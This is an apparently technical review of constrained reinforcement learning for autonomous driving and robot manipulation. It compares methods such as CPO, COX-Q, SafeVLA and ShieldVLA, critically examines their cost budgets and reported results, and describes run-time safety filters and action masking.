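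In the first task, the policy steered a car along a 3-metre-wide lane at a constant 50 km/h. Leaving the lane incurred a cost of 100, and the limit on average cost was 1. PPO, CPO and the parallel variant all learned to stay in the lane. During training, the car left the lane several times under PPO, while CPO and the parallel variant kept their average cost below the limit. The parallel variant also learned about 35% faster than CPO.

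In the second task, a single policy set the acceleration of three cars crossing an intersection on fixed paths. Each collision added 50 to the cost, and the limit on expected cost was 5. PPO settled at a cost of about 30, while both versions of CPO stayed near 5. Wen and colleagues concluded that their method can guarantee safety constraints during learning, but a limit of 5 still permits an average of one collision in every ten crossings. PPO's cost corresponds to about six in ten.

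The true rate could be higher still, because the method discounts later costs by 5% per step. A collision 20 steps away therefore counts as 18 instead of 50. PPO was also a weak baseline, because the reward, as the paper describes it, contains no penalty for collisions. This left PPO with little incentive to avoid them beyond the points for cars that got across.

### Busier intersections

A fairer test is to compare a constraint with a penalty in the reward. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison in the highway-env simulator. A car had to turn left, go straight or turn right at an intersection without traffic lights, among ten other vehicles. Two of the baselines subtracted a penalty from the reward for getting too close to another vehicle, and two used a cost limit. Several of the methods are based on soft actor-critic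 (SAC), which learns from stored experience as well as from its latest runs.

| Method | Collided or left the road | Neither crashed nor arrived |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| PPO with a proximity penalty | 20.9% | 0.3% |
| SAC with a proximity penalty | 13.7% | 1.4% |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 12.6% | 1.7% |
| Leng and colleagues' method | 1.6% | 0.5% |

The multiplier improved on the hand-set penalty by 1.1 percentage points, but results varied by about 4 points between training runs. CPO did worse than both. So neither standard constrained method clearly beat the hand-set penalty in this test.

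The new method's much lower rate comes from its safety critics, which also correct risky actions as the car drives, and its attention network, which lets the policy pick out the relevant vehicles whatever their number and order. When Leng and colleagues tested each part separately, plain SAC crashed in 15.2% of runs. Adding only the safety components reduced this to 7.6%, adding only the attention network to 4.3%, and adding both to 1.6%. Better use of information about the surrounding traffic therefore improved safety more than the constraint did. None of the baselines in the table had the attention network.

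The reward also conflicted with the constraint, because it penalised cars until they reached their destination. Leng and colleagues suggest that this led the baselines to rush through left turns. CPO averaged 10.7 metres per second over the three tasks, compared with 8.4 for the new method.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, found a similarly small gain from the Lagrange multiplier in SUMO, a traffic simulator. Averaged over four urban scenarios, the collision rate was 12% for plain SAC, 10% for SAC with the multiplier, and 4% for their own method. Their method learns to predict how other vehicles will respond, and it limits a risk score that combines the predicted cost with the uncertainty of the prediction.

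Crash rates varied widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. SAC with a multiplier crashed in 1% to 2% of runs when going straight across an intersection without lights, but in 23% at two successive signalled intersections in dense traffic. The new method still crashed in 9% of runs there.

### Overtaking on a highway, and driving on a racetrack

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026), none of the published methods came close to meeting the cost budget. The study used SMARTS, a simulator in which the surrounding vehicles react to the learning car. The car had to overtake a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway, or turn left at an intersection or T-junction without traffic lights. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side added a cost of 10 and ended the run. The budget was 0.01 per run, or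 one such event per 1,000 runs.

COX-Q limits cost while the car explores. Like some other learning algorithms, it deliberately tries actions that might turn out better than its current best guess. While the predicted cost is within budget, COX-Q reduces any deviation from that best guess that would take the cost over budget. Once the predicted cost exceeds the budget, it considers only deviations that improve the reward without raising the cost.

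After training, Li and colleagues tested every method on 2,000 runs per task. The table adds up the three kinds of unsafe event.

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction | Timeouts, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed by the budget | 2 | 2 | 2 | no limit |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 430 | 214 | 289 | 0 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 196 | 53 | 81 | 2 |
| CAL (cautious cost estimates) | 193 | 24 | 36 | 19 |
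| ORAC (unrestricted exploration) | 100 | 19 | 33 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 103 | 14 | 21 | 5 |

COX-Q had the fewest unsafe runs at the intersection and the T-junction, but its cost was still seven times the budget of 0.01 at the intersection and more than fifty times the budget when overtaking. Li and colleagues intended the budget to be out of reach so that training would keep pushing the cost down. The budget therefore works more like a goal of minimizing crashes than a limit.

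Some of the overtaking collisions may have been unavoidable, because other vehicles in the simulator change lanes instantly and without signalling, which leaves little or no time to react. If no policy can keep the expected cost within the budget, the multiplier λ keeps rising for as long as training continues. Suppose arriving earns a reward of 100, a collision adds 10 to the cost, and the car collides in 5% of its runs. Once λ exceeds 200, the policy scores higher if the car never sets off.

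ORAC, for example, timed out in 887 of the 2,000 overtaking runs, meaning it had not reached its goal after 60 seconds. The cars may have waited behind the slow vehicle instead of stopping altogether, but either way ORAC's low collision count partly reflects a failure to overtake. COX-Q had no timeouts in that task with the same budget, so a tight budget doesn't always lead to such behaviour. It does, however, make timeouts as important to report as collisions.

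COX-Q also had 4,582 unsafe events while training on the three tasks, not counting the first few thousand steps. CAL had fewer in every task, 3,958 in total, so the restriction on exploration did not give COX-Q the safest training. Because training took so long, each method had only one run per task, so small differences, such as 100 versus 103, are not meaningful.

On a racetrack, the limits can apply to the car's stability. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) constrains the yaw rate, which is how fast the car rotates, and the sideslip angle, which is the angle between the direction the car faces and the direction it travels, and is large in a skid. The program turns both limits into costs weighted with Lagrange multipliers, while leaving the track only reduces the reward. The policy first learns to follow a precomputed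 racing line and then to go faster.

In simulations of two tracks, the racing method improved performance while keeping a good balance between speed and stability, according to its developers. A cost based on the car's rotation has a clear advantage over a collision cost, because the car can measure its rotation continuously and doesn't have to crash to learn. However, the paper's vehicle model assumes that a tyre's sideways grip grows in proportion to its slip angle, whereas real tyres stop gaining grip beyond a certain angle, which is when a racing car becomes unstable.

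### Recorded city traffic

The traffic in these studies follows programmed rules. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, instead used situations recorded on real roads, taken from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and the Boston part of the nuPlan dataset. The MetaDrive simulator replayed the recordings with other vehicles that could respond to the learning car. The researchers trained on 5,000 scenarios from each dataset and tested on another 1,000.

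They wanted to know whether a constrained policy improves if it is warned before a collision or departure from the road. They trained an extra network to predict how many steps remain before the next such event, up to 60 steps ahead. The policy receives the network's probability for each interval along with its usual observations. The table shows the average cost and the share of scenarios in which the car reached its destination, before and after adding the predictions. The second row shows an algorithm with a plain multiplier, and the fourth shows one with a PID multiplier. The third and fifth rows show other constrained algorithms.

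| Algorithm | Waymo cost | Waymo arrivals | nuPlan cost | nuPlan arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |

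Only P3O improved on all four measures. With CPO, the predictions reduced the cost but also the number of arrivals. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suspect that the predictions and the trust region together made the policy too cautious. On nuPlan, the predictions more than doubled the cost of both TRPO-PID and OnCRPO, and OnCRPO also arrived less often.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya describe several of the gains as large and report effect sizes of up to 0.86, where 0.5 counts as large. But under their stated formula, a rise in arrivals from 81% to 90% across 1,000 test scenarios could produce an effect size of only about 0.3. They probably left scenarios in which the outcome stayed the same out of the calculation.

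CPO reached its destination in 88% of the Waymo scenarios and left the road in 16%. It must have done both in at least 4%, so reaching the destination doesn't necessarily mean the trip was safe. Even the replayed human drivers had an average cost of 0.16 and left the road in 2% of cases. Some of that is more likely to come from the maps or the replay than from bad driving, so an average cost of zero may be unattainable in this simulator.

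Average cost is particularly uninformative here. CPO's cost on Waymo averaged 2.00 with a standard deviation of 6.38, and cost can't be negative. The figures would be roughly the same if 91% of scenarios had zero cost and 9% had a cost of 22 each. A collision adds 2 to the cost at every step of contact, so a car that scrapes along a barrier for 11 steps would reach 22. A policy with this pattern would meet a budget of 2.5, and so would one that touches something briefly in every scenario.

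The predictions helped most clearly when the researchers added random errors to the distance measurements. CPO's average cost rose from about 2 to over 10 even at fairly low noise, but stayed below 3 with the predictions. The extra network takes about 52 milliseconds per prediction, which is about half the time available for each decision in a car that makes ten a second, though Keswani and Bhattacharyya consider this minimal.

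### What the budgets allow

Safety Gym's usual budget is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. Each step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a marked hazard or touching a fragile object, has a cost of 1, so the budget allows the robot to act unsafely in 2.5% of steps. One contact that lasts 25 steps counts the same as 25 separate one-step contacts. This budget is reasonable for comparing algorithms because it leaves a conflict between speed and safety, but it was never an estimate of acceptable harm. On a road, the same fraction would allow a car to be in collision for 1.5 seconds of every minute.

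Researchers often take such limits from earlier papers. Li and colleagues used a limit of 10 in similar navigation tasks, where episodes had 400 steps and each step was longer, which is again 2.5%. They took their driving limit of 0.01 from an earlier study. The table expresses the limits as events where possible, ignoring discounting. None of these tests involved a physical vehicle.

| Study and task | What has a cost | Limit | What the limit allows |
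|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, lane keeping | 100 for leaving the lane | 1 | 1 departure in 100 runs |
| Wen and colleagues, intersection | 50 per collision | 5 | 1 collision in 10 runs |
| Li and colleagues, SMARTS | 10 per unsafe event | 0.01 | 1 event in 1,000 runs |
| Leng and colleagues, intersection | Predicted overlap with another vehicle | 0.05 | No direct equivalent |
| Hu and colleagues, urban driving | Risk score between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | No direct equivalent |
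| Keswani and Bhattacharyya, recorded traffic | 2 per step of collision or off-road driving | Not stated | Unknown |

The two intersection budgets that can be converted into collision rates permit rates that differ by a factor of 100, and neither study derives its figure from accident data or a safety standard. The Waymo and nuPlan results are reported without a budget, so a reader can tell which policy had the lower cost but not whether any of them met its constraint. This weakens the main argument for constraints over penalties, which is that a designer can choose an acceptable rate in advance.

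Li and colleagues also trained simulated robots to run without exceeding a speed threshold, but the main text of their paper gives the budget as 5 speeding steps in 1,000, while the appendix gives 25. They report that COX-Q's finished policies had almost no cost, which would meet either budget. The discrepancy matters more for training, when COX-Q's cost stayed close to the budget.

On-policy methods, which learn only from the latest runs, generally stay within their cost limits more reliably than off-policy methods, which reuse older data. In Li and colleagues' navigation tasks, the on-policy methods kept to the limit but earned much less reward than the off-policy ones. COX-Q exceeded the limit early in training but also ended up below it. In the driving tasks, however, the on-policy PPO had the most unsafe runs. It may have needed more experience than the 512,000 steps that every method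 received.

### Learning from rare collisions

As the policy gets safer, a collision cost gives it less to learn from. If a car collides in half its runs, almost every batch of 100 runs contains examples of what to avoid, but if it collides once in 1,000 runs, about nine in ten batches contain none. The multiplier can still be about right on average, but a larger weight on cost doesn't help when the cost critic can't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. Hu and colleagues give this as the main reason constrained methods often fail to reach zero violations.

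Off-policy methods also tend to underestimate the cost. Suppose five actions all have a true future cost of 1, and the critic's estimates for them range from 0.6 to 1.4. The policy shifts towards the action estimated at 0.6 because it looks safest. If the budget is 0.8 and the program updates the multiplier λ from the critic's estimates, it lowers λ because the estimated cost is under budget, even though the true cost is over. Li and colleagues found that in their navigation tasks, this error limited safety more than the way the robot explored.

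One remedy is to assign a cost to near misses, which are much more common than collisions. Leng and colleagues did this at their intersection by projecting each vehicle's path forward and adding a cost if the vehicles' enlarged outlines overlapped. Li and colleagues tried time to collision and a similar measure of risk in SMARTS. Both sped up learning at first but led to worse policies in the end. Li and colleagues suspect that such measures cover only certain kinds of danger and make the policy less likely to find other solutions.

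Giving different events different costs caused another problem. When leaving the road had a lower cost than a collision, cars drove off the road to avoid crashing instead of learning to handle the traffic. Li and colleagues therefore gave both the same cost. This worked in their simulator, but the cost no longer teaches the policy to choose an empty verge over a collision with an oncoming lorry.

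Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, object to any cost that depends only on current positions and speeds. A car beside an intersection might be about to continue straight or to turn across the learning car's path, and a fixed formula can assign the same cost to both. They propose a cost based on the program's prediction of how the encounter will develop, so it is only as reliable as the program's predictions of other drivers.

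### Stricter limits and more cautious estimates

Several methods keep a cost limit but change what it applies to. One limits the average cost of the worst runs, called conditional value at risk, instead of the average over all runs. If 91% of runs have a cost of zero and 9% have a cost of 22, the overall average is about 2, but the average of the worst tenth is about 20. The policy would therefore fail a limit of 5 on the worst tenth. Estimating that average requires ten times as many runs to get the same number of examples, and there are already too few examples of rare collisions.

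COX-Q uses a mild form of this measure. Each of its five cost critics predicts a range of possible costs instead of a single number, and in the driving tasks the program averages roughly the worst half of the range. It can also discard the lowest predictions to counter underestimation. In the navigation tasks, the error in COX-Q's cost estimates shrank towards zero during training, while the other methods' estimates were either too high or unstable. Leng and colleagues use a simpler precaution. They train two safety critics and always use the higher estimate.

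COX-Q, CAL and ORAC also add a penalty that grows with the square of the estimated overrun. With Li and colleagues' setting, an overrun of 2 adds a penalty of 20, whatever the value of λ. The penalty takes effect immediately, which addresses the multiplier's slow response, but it depends on the critic just as the multiplier does.

A different approach applies the limit to each state. The usual formula limits only the total cost, so a very safe stretch of motorway can make up for a dangerous intersection. Leng and colleagues penalize the amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the limit in each situation and give no credit for being below it, so safe situations can't offset dangerous ones. This still doesn't guarantee that the limit holds at every step, because training only discourages exceeding it and the critic may misjudge which situations are dangerous.

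Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, go further and abandon limits on expected cost. They point out that such limits can still permit violations, especially early in training or in unfamiliar conditions. Their system calculates a safe following distance from the speeds and braking limits of both vehicles, much as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does. That distance determines which of up to 11 small networks may choose whether to speed up, slow down, hold speed or change lanes.

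Yan and colleagues tested it in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, connected to a motion platform on which a person can sit and drive. They report that it was considerably safer and more efficient than existing methods in random two-lane traffic. The tests used no physical car, and the system read the exact position and speed of every vehicle from the simulator. On a road, it would have to get those values from sensors, and an error of a few metres in the measured gap could make an unsafe distance look safe.

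## Limiting expected cost in robot manipulation and walking

Many costs in robotics occur far more often than collisions do in driving, so training has more examples to learn from. An untrained walking robot can exceed a joint's torque limit many times a second, and the simulator records every violation. For robots that handle objects, costs also include pressing too hard, knocking a glass off a shelf or touching a hot stove.

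| Setting | What adds to the cost | What a physical robot needs to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Joint torque, speed or angle beyond its limit; a knee or the body hitting the ground | Mainly joint sensors |
| Robot hand | Unsafe joint angles or finger positions; fingers or arm hitting each other or an obstacle | Joint sensors and a model of the robot's shape; cameras for obstacles |
| Inserting a peg | Force along the peg above a set limit | A force sensor |
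| Household tasks | Collisions, damaged or fallen objects, contact with dangerous equipment | Cameras and reliable recognition of objects |

A simulator knows all of these quantities exactly, but a physical robot may not notice that it has cracked a plate.

### Walking robots

Engineers usually train walking robots with a reward that has many terms, such as speed, smoothness, torque and foot slip, and they must choose a weight for each. In 2023, Yunho Kim and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, replaced most of these terms with constraints. Some constraints limit the probability of an event, such as a joint passing its limit. The cost is 1 at each step where the event happens, and the budget is the largest allowed share of such steps. Other constraints limit the average of a physical quantity, such as how fast the feet slip.

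For each constraint, training adds log(d − C) times a small constant to the objective, where C is the policy's cost and d is the budget. With a budget of 0.05, the logarithm is −3.2 at a cost of 0.01, −4.6 at 0.04 and −6.9 at 0.049, so the penalty grows faster as the cost nears the budget. The logarithm is undefined once the cost reaches the budget, and an untrained robot exceeds nearly all of its budgets. Kim and colleagues therefore set a temporary budget slightly above the current cost and lower it as the robot improves. They trained controllers for several legged robots this way, tested them in simulation and on hardware, and had to tune only one reward weight.

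Constraints as Terminations, which Elliot Chane-Sane and colleagues published in 2024, needs even less machinery. Ordinary training already ends an episode when the robot falls, so the robot loses the reward it would have earned later. The method extends this to every constraint, but a violation ends the episode only with a certain probability:

δ = the largest value, over all constraints, of pᵢ × min(vᵢ / Vᵢ, 1)

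Here vᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, Vᵢ is roughly the largest excess in recent training, and pᵢ is the highest probability the designer allows for that constraint. Suppose the torque limit is 3 newton-metres, the robot uses 3.6, the largest recent excess is 1.2 and pᵢ is 0.2. Then δ is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. The simulation can continue because the program only multiplies all later reward by 0.9. After three such steps in a row, later reward counts for 73% of its original value.

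A designer can set pᵢ to 1 for a serious event, such as the body hitting the ground, and much lower for a slight excess of torque. The later rewards must be positive, or the robot would gain by ending the episode early. Chane-Sane and colleagues ran the resulting policies on Solo, a small four-legged research robot, which crossed difficult obstacles. However, the method has no budget, so the designer can't choose the violation rate in advance.

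This training is much better suited to enforcing joint and torque limits than to preventing collisions with people. A robot with 12 joints that acts 50 times a second produces 600 torque readings a second, and each one shows how far the joint is from its limit. The cost critic therefore has plenty of examples to learn from, including near misses. The simulator needs a good model of the robot but doesn't need to model anyone else's behaviour. Limiting the average is also a reasonable way to control wear, since a motor can often tolerate a brief overload.

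Limiting expected cost is poorly suited to protecting people in the robot's path. Collisions with people should be too rare to learn from, engineers can't stage them on real robots, and a simulated person may not move the way a startled person would. A budget that permits one collision in 1,000 runs would be unacceptable in most workplaces.

### Robot hands

Even for joints, a limit on the total cost of a run can allow a short, severe violation. In *MDPO*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained robot hands with a limit of 35 on the total cost of a run and a limit of 1 on the cost of any single step. Ignoring discounting, a run that stayed at the per-step limit would reach the total limit in 35 steps.

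Standard algorithms handle sums of costs, so the program has to turn the per-step limit into a limit on a sum. It records the highest cost so far and counts only increases above it. If a run has costs of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, the increases are 0.2, 0.4, 0 and 0.3. They add up to 0.9, which is the highest cost of the run.

Each update has two stages. The first improves the policy for reward alone. The second reduces both kinds of cost while keeping the policy close to the first stage's result. Each kind of cost has its own weight. Zhou and colleagues present the method as an alternative to Lagrange multipliers, but the weights adjust in much the same way.

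The per-step limit is also weaker than its name suggests, because the program adjusts the limit's weight using the 95th percentile of the highest cost in each run. One run in 20 can therefore exceed the limit by any amount without raising the weight. Although MDPO stands for multi-constraint dexterous policy optimization, both limits apply to the same cost function. A designer who wants separate limits for finger positions and arm collisions would need to extend it, whereas Kim and colleagues' method for walking robots already handles many separate costs.

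Zhou and colleagues tested MDPO on five simulated tasks from ReDMan, a benchmark for robot hands, with three training runs per task. The tasks range from limiting the hand's joints to grasping an object with an arm and hand together. The learning curves generally show costs below or close to the total limit and success rates that match or beat those of three other constrained methods. The advantage was clearest in grasping. The hand had more per-step violations with only the total limit, which supports using both total and per-step limits.

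They also ran the grasping policy on a physical Tianji arm with a WujiHand, which has several jointed fingers. It grasped the object, but they don't report the number of trials, the success rate or the measured cost. The test shows that the policy can work on hardware, but not whether it keeps to its limits there.

### Force when inserting a part

Pushing a peg into a tight hole at an angle can jam it or damage the workpiece. The contact force depends on friction, alignment and the controller's gain, which sets how stiffly the arm tracks its target position. In *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, He and Deng (2026) trained one policy to adjust the gain for different force limits.

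The policy receives the force limit as an input, along with the peg's position and the contact forces. It outputs a small correction to the arm's motion, an insertion speed and a gain. The controller then limits the gain to an allowed range, which is not one of the policy's inputs. If the range is 200 to 600 and the policy outputs 700, the controller applies at most 600.

This guarantees the limit on the gain but not the limit on force. The controller can choose the gain, but the force results from physical contact and depends on friction that the policy can't observe. The policy therefore has to learn to respect the force limit during training, and He and Deng state that they have tested this but not proved it. They set no budget for expected cost.

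In simulation, the policy inserted the peg without exceeding the force limit in 85.8% of attempts, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points across five training runs. A controller with a fixed gain in the middle of the range did so in 50.1%. The policy inserted the peg at different speeds for different force limits, including limits looser than any in training. A version without the force limit as an input did not adapt. An ordinary Lagrangian method trains for one budget at a time, so this approach could be more practical for a factory with many materials, if it works on hardware.

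### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot actions. Developers usually train it to imitate recorded demonstrations, which contain no explicit safety limits. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added such limits to a model that controls a simulated mobile robot with an arm. The robot has to find an object, pick one up, or do both in a task called Fetch.

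They built the constraints in four steps:

1. They wrote safety predicates, which are tests that return 1 for unsafe behaviour and 0 otherwise. Some look at one moment, such as touching a live stove. Others look at a sequence, such as nudging a knife that later falls off a table.
2. They turned each predicate into a cost. A violation at one moment costs 1 at that step, while a sequence costs 1 at its last step.
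3. They filled simulated homes with situations likely to cause violations, including narrow corners, fragile collections and obstacles that the robot has seen but that are no longer in view. They drew on 150,000 room layouts and 800,000 objects.
4. They fine-tuned the model with a Lagrange multiplier on the cost, for 15 million steps on the simpler tasks and 25 million on Fetch.

The costs are crude in two ways. The knife incurs a cost of 1 when it falls, so the learning algorithm has to attribute that cost to the earlier nudge. Touching a live stove also incurs the same cost as bumping into a door.

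The main comparison is with FLaRe, which fine-tunes the same kind of model for task success alone.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

Zhang and colleagues report an 83.58% reduction in cost, which matches the drop in total cost across the three tasks. For Fetch alone, cost falls by 81.4%, but the robot still commits about eight violations per attempt, some of which may be successive steps of a single contact.

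SafeVLA's cost budget was 20% of the cost that FLaRe reached in training, so a baseline with a higher cost would have given SafeVLA a looser limit. If FLaRe's training cost on Fetch was close to the 43.36 in the table, the budget was about 8.7. SafeVLA's cost of 8.08 would meet that budget, but another table in the same paper lists 8.98 for what appears to be the same result, which would exceed it.

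A fixed penalty did worse than the multiplier here, reducing the Fetch cost to 18.19 while success fell to 45%. The training scenes also mattered, because a robot trained with a constraint can only learn to avoid the accidents that happen in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained the object-finding policy with the same multiplier in plain single rooms, its cost rose from 1.85 to 5.01 and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%.

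SafeVLA's learned safe behaviour held up well when the robot had to pursue goals it could not reach, with an average cost of 2.20 compared with 71.68 for FLaRe. It was less robust to new surroundings, and changing the colours in the scene raised its Fetch cost from 8.98 to 15.34.

All of these figures come from simulation. Zhang and colleagues also tried a pick-up task on two physical Realman arms with robot hands. They describe obstacle avoidance consistent with the simulation, but they give no success rate or cost for the test. A separate program first converted the camera images into object positions, so the test avoided much of the difficulty of acting on real images.

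### Separating reward from recovery

A Lagrange multiplier penalizes predicted cost everywhere, even in an empty room. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) applies the penalty only where a safety critic predicts danger. The critic estimates the worst future safety margin. If a robot's future distances from the edge of a danger zone are 40, 15, −5 and 30 centimetres, the worst margin is −5 centimetres, and the larger distances before and after don't offset it.

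When the critic predicts a comfortable margin, training adjusts the policy only to increase reward. Otherwise, it only shifts the action towards what the critic rates as safer. Like a multiplier, this correction still strengthens and weakens with the measured cost, but it no longer affects behaviour in states that the critic rates as safe. The critic is used only during training, so the finished robot has no run-time filter.

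To train the critic, a separate vision-language model rates each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. A simple statistical model then calibrates the ratings against one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. People don't have to label every frame this way, but the method marks harmless frames in an unsafe run as unsafe.

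The table compares SafeVLA with ShieldVLA. Success requires reaching the goal without any violation.

| Simulated task | Success | Cost | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car avoiding obstacles | 22% → 32% | 2.66 → 1.30 | 51% |
| TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot | 34% → 54% | 14.6 → 6.90 | 53% |
| Household navigation | 59% → 68% | 1.82 → 1.44 | 21% |
| Household Fetch | 34% → 49% | 8.98 → 5.50 | 39% |
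| Franka arm reaching past an obstacle | 34% → 45% | 13.4 → 3.50 | 74% |

The five cost reductions in Tayal and Nambi's results average about 47%, not the 57% they report. Calculating the reduction from total costs gives 55%. The improvement is still substantial and appears in every task.

SafeVLA's success rate on Fetch is also lower under the stricter definition of success. Its developers reported success in 63.7% of attempts, but in Tayal and Nambi's test it completed only 34% without a violation. ShieldVLA completed just under half without one.

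On the TurtleBot, the same critic with an ordinary penalty in every state gave a cost of 7.80 and a success rate of 33%. Most of the fall in cost from SafeVLA's 14.6 therefore seems to come from the critic, while separating reward from recovery mainly raised the success rate. Using a plain collision signal instead of the visual ratings gave even lower costs on the TurtleBot (2.80) and the Franka arm (1.20), but much lower success rates. Tayal and Nambi have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

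### Training inside a predicted video

*SafeDojo* (2026) describes a way to fine-tune a VLA without a conventional simulator during policy training. The policy trains inside a video model that predicts what the camera would show after each action. One network estimates from the predicted frames whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the probability that the robot touches an obstacle at each step.

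For every starting situation, the program tries 16 sequences of actions and compares their predicted rewards and costs. It favours sequences with above-average reward and below-average cost, using a Lagrange multiplier to weight the cost. The cost of a sequence is the average contact probability over its 16 riskiest steps, and the cost limit is 0.2. The video model still had to learn what collisions look like, so its developers trained it on 1,500 simulated runs for each group of four tasks, and half of those runs included collisions.

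On simulated tasks with an obstacle near the target object, SafeDojo completed 53.25% without a collision, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA. With obstacles in new positions, SafeDojo completed 49.62% and SafeVLA 49.50%, which is practically equal.

SafeDojo's lead in the first test comes mostly from finishing more tasks. On average across the 16 tasks in that test, SafeDojo avoided collisions in about 73% of runs and SafeVLA in 71%. When the obstacles were moved, SafeVLA avoided collisions slightly more often, in 76% of runs compared with 74% for SafeDojo.

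Meeting the budget was also a poor indicator of actual collisions. In the task the developers examined most closely, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget, but the robot still hit the obstacle in 28% of test runs. They acknowledge that keeping the predicted cost within the limit does not show that the actual cost is within it.

The results on physical robots are much stronger. On Franka arms, *SafeDojo* reports ten trials of each of five tasks, such as putting bread in a toaster with a box in the way. Its method completed 38 of the 50 trials, 35 of them without touching the box. SafeVLA completed 20, 18 of them without contact. WoVR, which also trains inside a video model but has no safety constraint, completed 33, 11 of them without contact.

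Fifty trials are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely, but a gap of 35 to 18 is unlikely to be due to chance. The physical arms learned from 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so training the policy did not require them to crash. However, the cost records only whether the robot touches an obstacle, so a light touch counts the same as a hard collision.

### Do visual warnings come early enough?

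A model could in principle predict a collision from camera images, whereas a collision cost is recorded only on impact. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested this idea in driving and racing simulators. They used CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption, without modifying it. Scores for captions of good driving added a small bonus to the reward, and they used scores for captions of imminent crashes in updating the Lagrange multiplier.

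An episode counted as a catastrophe if its cost was more than four times the budget. In the hardest driving setting, with dense traffic and a large map, the catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. In the medium setting, it went from 26.0% to 28.0%, too small a change to matter, and in the easy setting it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%.

The improvement in heavy traffic does not seem to come from early warnings. On the racetrack, Tetteh and Fleming examined up to 40 steps before each collision and found no rise in the crash scores. Those scores also had almost no effect on the multiplier. The program averages the scores over a whole round of training before using them, so even an informative score would have lost its information about when a crash was likely.

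Some of the gain may come from the agent driving less. In the hardest setting, 28.6% of episodes with the CLIP signals had no cost but very little reward, compared with 5.2% without them. Repeating the same training run shifted the catastrophe rate in that setting by 8.2 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The result doesn't directly apply to ShieldVLA, because its vision-language model answers specific questions about distance and heading, and its critic uses those answers frame by frame. It would still be useful to check whether ShieldVLA's ratings worsen in the seconds before a violation, while the robot can still stop.

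## Checking a vehicle's actions before they are carried out

A limit on average cost still permits single dangerous actions, which a run-time filter can catch before the car carries them out. The filter runs as a loop, usually several times a second:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as an acceleration or a lane change.
2. A model predicts where the action would take the car and where nearby vehicles could be by then.
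3. The filter checks whether the car could still perform a fallback manoeuvre afterwards, such as braking to a stop in its lane.
4. If it could, the car carries out the action and the filter stores the new fallback. If it couldn't, the filter substitutes a safe action or starts the fallback it stored last time.

Checking for a fallback is much stricter than checking for a collision. Suppose the earlier car, which needs 37.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, is 50 metres from a stationary lorry and the policy proposes holding that speed for another second. The car would hit nothing in that second, but it would then have only 35 metres in which to stop, so the filter rejects the proposal and the car brakes immediately. If the lorry were 60 metres away, the car would have 45 metres left and the filter would accept the proposal.

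If the car starts with a valid fallback and every accepted action leaves it with another, it always has one. This proof holds only if the brakes work as modelled, the measured positions are correct and other drivers stay within the assumed limits. The safety critics of Leng and colleagues also correct actions as the car drives, but no such proof applies to them because they rely on a learned estimate of danger.

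### Removing unsafe manoeuvres from a list

Highway driving policies often choose from a short list of actions, such as keeping the lane, moving left or moving right. The network scores each action by its predicted reward. Action masking removes the unsafe actions before the program picks the highest score. If moving left scores 8, keeping the lane 6 and moving right 3, but the gap on the left is too short, the car keeps its lane.

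A mask blocks unsafe actions from the first episode, when the network's scores are still meaningless, whereas a collision penalty works only once the policy has learned from it. If the check is correct, the policy can therefore explore without crashing. The mask must always leave at least one safe action available, which is another reason to keep a fallback ready.

In 2018, Branka Mirchevska, Matthias Althoff and colleagues combined a deep Q-network, which scores a fixed list of actions, with a formal safety check on lane changes. The network received only 13 numbers describing the traffic. On simulated highways, it learned to stay close to a desired speed without causing collisions, and it outperformed a complex rule-based driver. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar simulated agent whose decisions were carried out by conventional feedback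 controllers. A short-horizon safety check made its learning more efficient and stable. A short horizon is risky if the check looks only for collisions, because the car may already be too close to stop when the check first predicts one.

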